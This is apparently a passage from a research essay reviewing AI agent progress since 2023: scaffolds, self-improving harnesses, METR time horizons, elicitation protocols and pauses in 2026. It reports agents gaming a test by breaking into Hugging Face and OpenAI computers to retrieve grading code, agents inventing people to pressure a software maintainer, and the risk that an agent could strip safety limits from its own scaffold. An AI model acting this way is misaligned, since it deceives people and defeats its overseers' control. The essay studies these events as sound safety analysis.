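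Several commenters thought that little of this hidden capability was left. One argued that developers had already used reinforcement learning to draw out most of what was easy to reach. Another pointed to METR's experiments, in which work on scaffolds had helped less than waiting six months for developers to improve their post-training. A third asked for an example of something useful that a current model could do only with better scaffolding. Alfour replied that failing to think of one proved little, since nobody could have listed the later uses of older models either. That is a fair point about unknown abilities, but it makes his claim hard to test. One commenter suggested testing it by checking whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months ago can match today's when people make every effort to improve their results.

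There is evidence on both sides. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that the scaffold SWE-agent solved 49.0% of SWE-bench tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2% with Claude Opus 4, while different scaffolds with Opus 4 or 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. On Alfour's side, the UK AI Security Institute found that new models in a minimal loop had historically failed to match the best agent from the previous generation, so for a while a very good scaffold improved results more than one new generation of models did.

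One of the critics conceded that models might still have hidden ability at messy tasks whose results are hard to check. Another conceded that the rise of reasoning models had revealed an overhang in post-training. Ladish's argument also allows for post-training gains, but the public gets less warning of them because the change happens inside a company.

### Safety tests that allow for better scaffolds

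Ladish gives the example of a GPT-5 that looks safe until somebody builds a scaffold for it, a risk that is now a standard concern in safety testing. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* starts from the premise that models need to be tested at the upper limit of their abilities, because prompts and tools can improve them after training.

METR has published guidelines on how to do this. Evaluators first fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best scaffold available. They improve the agent on practice tasks before running the real test. If the agent fails for a reason that a little work would remove, such as refusing on ethical grounds or submitting an unchecked answer with plenty of tokens left, they fix the problem or count the task as a success. If it fails because it reasons wrongly about a difficult technical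 idea, and work on the practice tasks has not helped, they count the task as a failure.

Finally, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically, and that their safety margin is large enough to cover later improvements. Ideally, another team then tries to prove them wrong. METR called the guidelines informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

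Davidson and colleagues proposed a similar margin, which they called a "safety buffer", where protective measures begin at a capability level below the one considered dangerous. For example, if a developer considers a model dangerous once it completes half of a set of tasks, a ten-point buffer would require protection at 40%. Choosing the size is difficult because ten points would have covered METR's gain with GPT-4 in 2024, but not Palisade's 42-point gain with GPT-4o. A buffer can be smaller if the first test already uses a good scaffold.

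### Scaffolds that models write themselves

Ladish also worried about a model that keeps improving its own scaffold. Within months, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) built a working version, described in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. They started with a short program that prompts GPT-4 to improve a piece of code and keeps the highest-scoring version, then ran this program on its own code. After four rounds, the new version was better at five kinds of problem it had not been optimised for. On one type of logic puzzle, its score rose from 21% to 75%. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the program got worse with each round of rewriting.

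The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, introduced, applies the idea to a full coding agent. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stays fixed. The process begins with an archive containing one simple agent, which can run commands and edit files, and repeats these steps:

1. A control program picks an agent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
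2. That agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code.
3. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks, with more tasks for those that do well.
4. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

Keeping the weaker agents matters because some of them lead to better ones later. After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent do all the rewriting, progress slowed much earlier, which suggests that better agents were also better at improving agents, as Ladish had feared.

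The original agent was weak, though, and much of the gain from the two weeks of rewriting only brought it level with mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold written by people. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of a sample of 200 tasks and the best new one solved 59.5%. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that the same model solved 52.8% of SWE-bench in mini-SWE-agent.

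*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several successors, including Live-SWE-agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) gave four models a 49-line scaffold and let each rewrite it five times. The table shows the models' average scores on new tasks from five benchmarks, with Codex or Claude Code for comparison.

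| Model | Original 49 lines | Codex or Claude Code | Scaffold the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7 | 59.6 | 60.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8 | 58.9 | 59.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2 | 54.3 | 55.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5 | 54.8 | 37.2 |

Three of the models roughly matched the work of professional engineers, but none clearly surpassed it. Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement came from runs that had previously crashed or run out of time. For example, its new scaffold shortened very long outputs to fit within the model's input limit. GPT-5.6 Luna made its agent worse by deleting more and more of the conversation, including the user's requests. The process did not check whether a change had raised the score. Xu also warns that an agent could remove safety restrictions written into its scaffold, and recommends keeping them where the agent cannot edit them.

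Even successfully rewriting a scaffold may help no more than letting the model try again. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two with the same number of attempts on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. When the agents had no tests to check their answers, the original scaffold averaged 68.2% and automatic rewriting averaged 67.4%. Letting the model make five attempts and choose the best gave 72.3%.

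Rewriting the scaffold did help in long, unfamiliar games. On ARC-AGI-3, adapting the scaffold to each game led to scores 80% higher than repeatedly revising attempts in a fixed scaffold. Wang and colleagues think it helped because the games leave room for improvement, require the agent to adapt to new rules, and provide detailed feedback. Running a software company, Ladish's example of a complex plan, also requires adaptation, but the feedback is slower and much harder to interpret.

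## How agents became capable after 2023, how fast, and what harm followed

The agent programs of spring 2023 faded. Seth Herd had predicted in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* that bots would fill the internet within a year, but he later concluded that these programs had not used up the agency overhang at all. Almost none of them worked, and the public projects had put little effort into memory or keeping an agent on task. He therefore still expected a discontinuity, though perhaps a softened one, since an agent would probably half work before it worked well.

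Around the end of 2024, Herd gave three reasons why progress had been slow. Agents had trouble with web pages. People seldom write down all the steps of their reasoning, so models had learned little about those steps from their training text and needed special training. Companies had also been more interested in improving models than agents. Herd saw that preference changing and expected faster progress, but he now also expected agents to go relatively slowly from being weaker than people to being dangerously superhuman.

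### Training in place of scaffolding

Until 2023, developers improved models mainly by scaling up the first stage of training, in which models learn from text. OpenAI scaled this stage up a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Developers then made little progress in scaling it further, and instead trained their existing models with large amounts of reinforcement learning.

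A program can mark the training tasks, such as solving mathematics problems or writing code that passes tests, so nobody has to show the model how to reason. Karpathy wrote in a review of 2025, quoted by Willison (2025), that models trained this way spontaneously learn to break problems into intermediate steps and to go back and forth until they work something out. The same method can reward an agent for finishing a job with a browser or a command line, so it also rewards noticing that a command has failed and trying another.

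GPT-4 probably did not already have all of this ability in latent form. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, from a course on post-training, traces the main ideas to earlier research and discusses why they only recently became effective. One reason is that base models had to be good enough first, which several sources date to around 2024. If so, probably nobody could have turned the GPT-4 of April 2023 into a strong agent overnight by writing code or training it.

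### Small errors and long plans

The 20-step plan that works only about 36% of the time at 95% reliability per step works about 82% of the time at 99%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this calculation around to find the number of steps H that a model can complete with probability s, when each step succeeds with probability p:

H ≈ ln(s) / ln(p).

Halving a model's error rate per step roughly doubles the length of the plan it has an even chance of completing. At those odds, a model that errs on 2% of steps can complete a plan of 34 steps, and one that errs on 0.5% can complete 138. That improvement would look small on a test of single steps, so people who watch only short-task scores could easily miss rapid growth in agency, as Ladish feared.

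The formula assumes a constant error rate, but Sinha and colleagues found that models made errors more often as a task went on. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Most of the models did the first step almost perfectly, yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without reasoning first.

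Sinha and colleagues then planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more they planted, the more new mistakes the models made, and larger models were no less affected. Recent models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. They could also do many more steps in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps, while its reasoning version, R1, managed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100.

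AutoGPT had run into a similar problem when it took its own misjudgements as fact. The experiment also separates weak planning from weak execution, which Ladish treated together, since these models failed at execution even when given a perfect plan.

### How fast the gap narrowed

According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the best models in late 2023 completed less than 5% of software tasks that take a person an hour or more. By mid-2025, the success rate was above 40%. Ladish had worried about a transition that could take only weeks or months, but this one was still incomplete after well over a year.

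The task-completion time horizon that METR measures had been doubling about every seven months. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that much more reinforcement learning would raise the horizon to eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached about two hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Greenblatt found that progress had sped up somewhat, but without very large jumps.

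Forecasters soon made the opposite mistake of predicting too little progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, up from about five for Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026) admits in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by early March this already looked much too low, because METR had put Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, at about 12 hours. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the size of the increase is unclear, but even someone who follows these measurements so closely was surprised within weeks.

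*METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, puts the growth at about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024. It forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. The slowdown had not arrived by November 2026, when METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks. By then, models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

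Cyber tasks show a similar pattern. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute cut its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 between November 2025 and February 2026. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially beat both trends.

| Tasks | Period | Doubling time in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Long-run average to 2025 | 6.9 | Greenblatt |
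| Software | 2024 | 6.1 | Greenblatt |
| Software | January to August 2025 | 4.4 | Greenblatt |
| Cyber | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 | AISI |
| Software, with longer tasks added | Reported in November 2026 | 3.6 | Faisal |

Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a 40-hour week requires 5.3 doublings, which is about three years at the long-run rate and 19 months at the latest rate.

The rate of growth is more certain than the time horizons themselves. In the task suite that METR introduced in January 2026, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest had estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian,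 2026) shows that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The recent doublings therefore represent more improvement than some of the early ones.

Progress seems to have accelerated from around 2024, with some large steps between releases but no single jump. The closest match to Ladish's sudden change during training may be a newer version of Mythos Preview that AISI received after its first tests. It was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks on small, undefended networks, whereas the earlier version had completed only one.

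### A software company and a cancer research program

Ladish's two examples of complex plans involve more than long programming tasks. The Remote Labor Index is somewhat closer to them. Its 240 real freelance projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

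The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index, gives 4.17% for a later agent and 16.1% for Fable 5 in July 2026. The model accounts for only part of Fable 5's gain, because it also had a better scaffold and could spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the other models tested in that round. In the scaffold, a second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The success rate had risen sixteenfold in 13 months, but clients would still reject most of the work.

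Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave models its staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that these newer models also fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee.

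Models seem particularly weak at judgement. In one task in METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to work like this, where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. Much of running a company is work of this kind, and so is nearly all of choosing which cancer treatments to investigate.

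A 50% success rate is also a low bar for either job. Under the simple model of equal, independent steps, an agent with a 40-hour horizon at 50% would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of up to about 35 minutes. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because real agents can correct some of their mistakes. But none of these tests had an agent run a company or a laboratory for months, and the horizon for that is unknown.

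### What capable agents did

Ladish expected agents with both abilities to be much better at acquiring resources and manipulating people. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #195* (November 2026), quotes OpenAI's account of five agents that built on the work of others to run commands on the company's own research computers and retrieve private grading code.

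These agents did acquire access to computers, though apparently only to do well on a test. The philosopher Toby Ord has asked how the powers of such swarms grow as more agents join. A single agent's time horizon doesn't measure that growth, and Ladish did not discuss the question.

The clearest evidence on manipulation comes from AISI's *Incident Report*. In late July 2026 the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. An agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the challenge, and later agents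 found and used what it had left.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off misuse filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents behaved this way in some runs with correct instructions too, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. AISI found no real-world harm from the behaviour, and no agent tried to break out of the secure test environment. AISI could not tell how far the agent understood that the people were real.

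People can also use agents to do harm. In a study by the research institute RAND, participants had up to eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025, yet they almost never solved the harder hacking challenges. In 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code with Sonnet and Opus 4.6 for *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026). The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in all, from simple prompts that required almost no knowledge of hacking.

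The researchers wrote those prompts themselves and tested no novices, so the result only suggests what a novice could do. Both the model and the scaffold changed, so the result also does not separate their contributions. The experiments with fixed models found little difference between decent scaffolds, but the difference between a chatbot that can only advise a person and an agent that runs commands itself is much larger.

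By autumn, attackers outside the laboratory were using agents too. CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in such hacks since September. The centre described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

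No agent in these cases built up money or lasting influence, or manipulated a large group of people, which is much of what Ladish feared. In 2025, AISI raised the related possibility of self-replication. Models' success rate on its simplified tests had risen from 5% to 60% in two years, but AISI had not seen a model try to copy itself spontaneously.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Ladish also expected capable agents to improve themselves, and the evidence for this is stronger. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have little to check.

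OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured the effect of a better model. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, making them 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with a single task whose result is easy to measure. Choosing what to research is a different skill, and models have designed useless evaluations for METR, which suggests that people still have to supply much of that skill.

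Ladish worried most about a loop in which a model rewrites its own scaffold, which takes little computing power. So far, that loop has mattered less than another, in which agents help people train the next model. Training still takes an enormous amount of computing power, so a company or a government can slow the process by limiting large training runs, as Ladish wanted.

### The pause

Developers kept training stronger models after 2023, and they trained them directly to be agents, without first spending years on weak models such as GPT-3. The pauses came in 2026 and were short. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI would pause some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. From September 20 to October 1, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026)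 describes the changes that followed: frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

These measures resemble the strong security Ladish asked for, but OpenAI adopted them to continue work on very capable agents, which he had wanted to put off.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued in the meantime. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.
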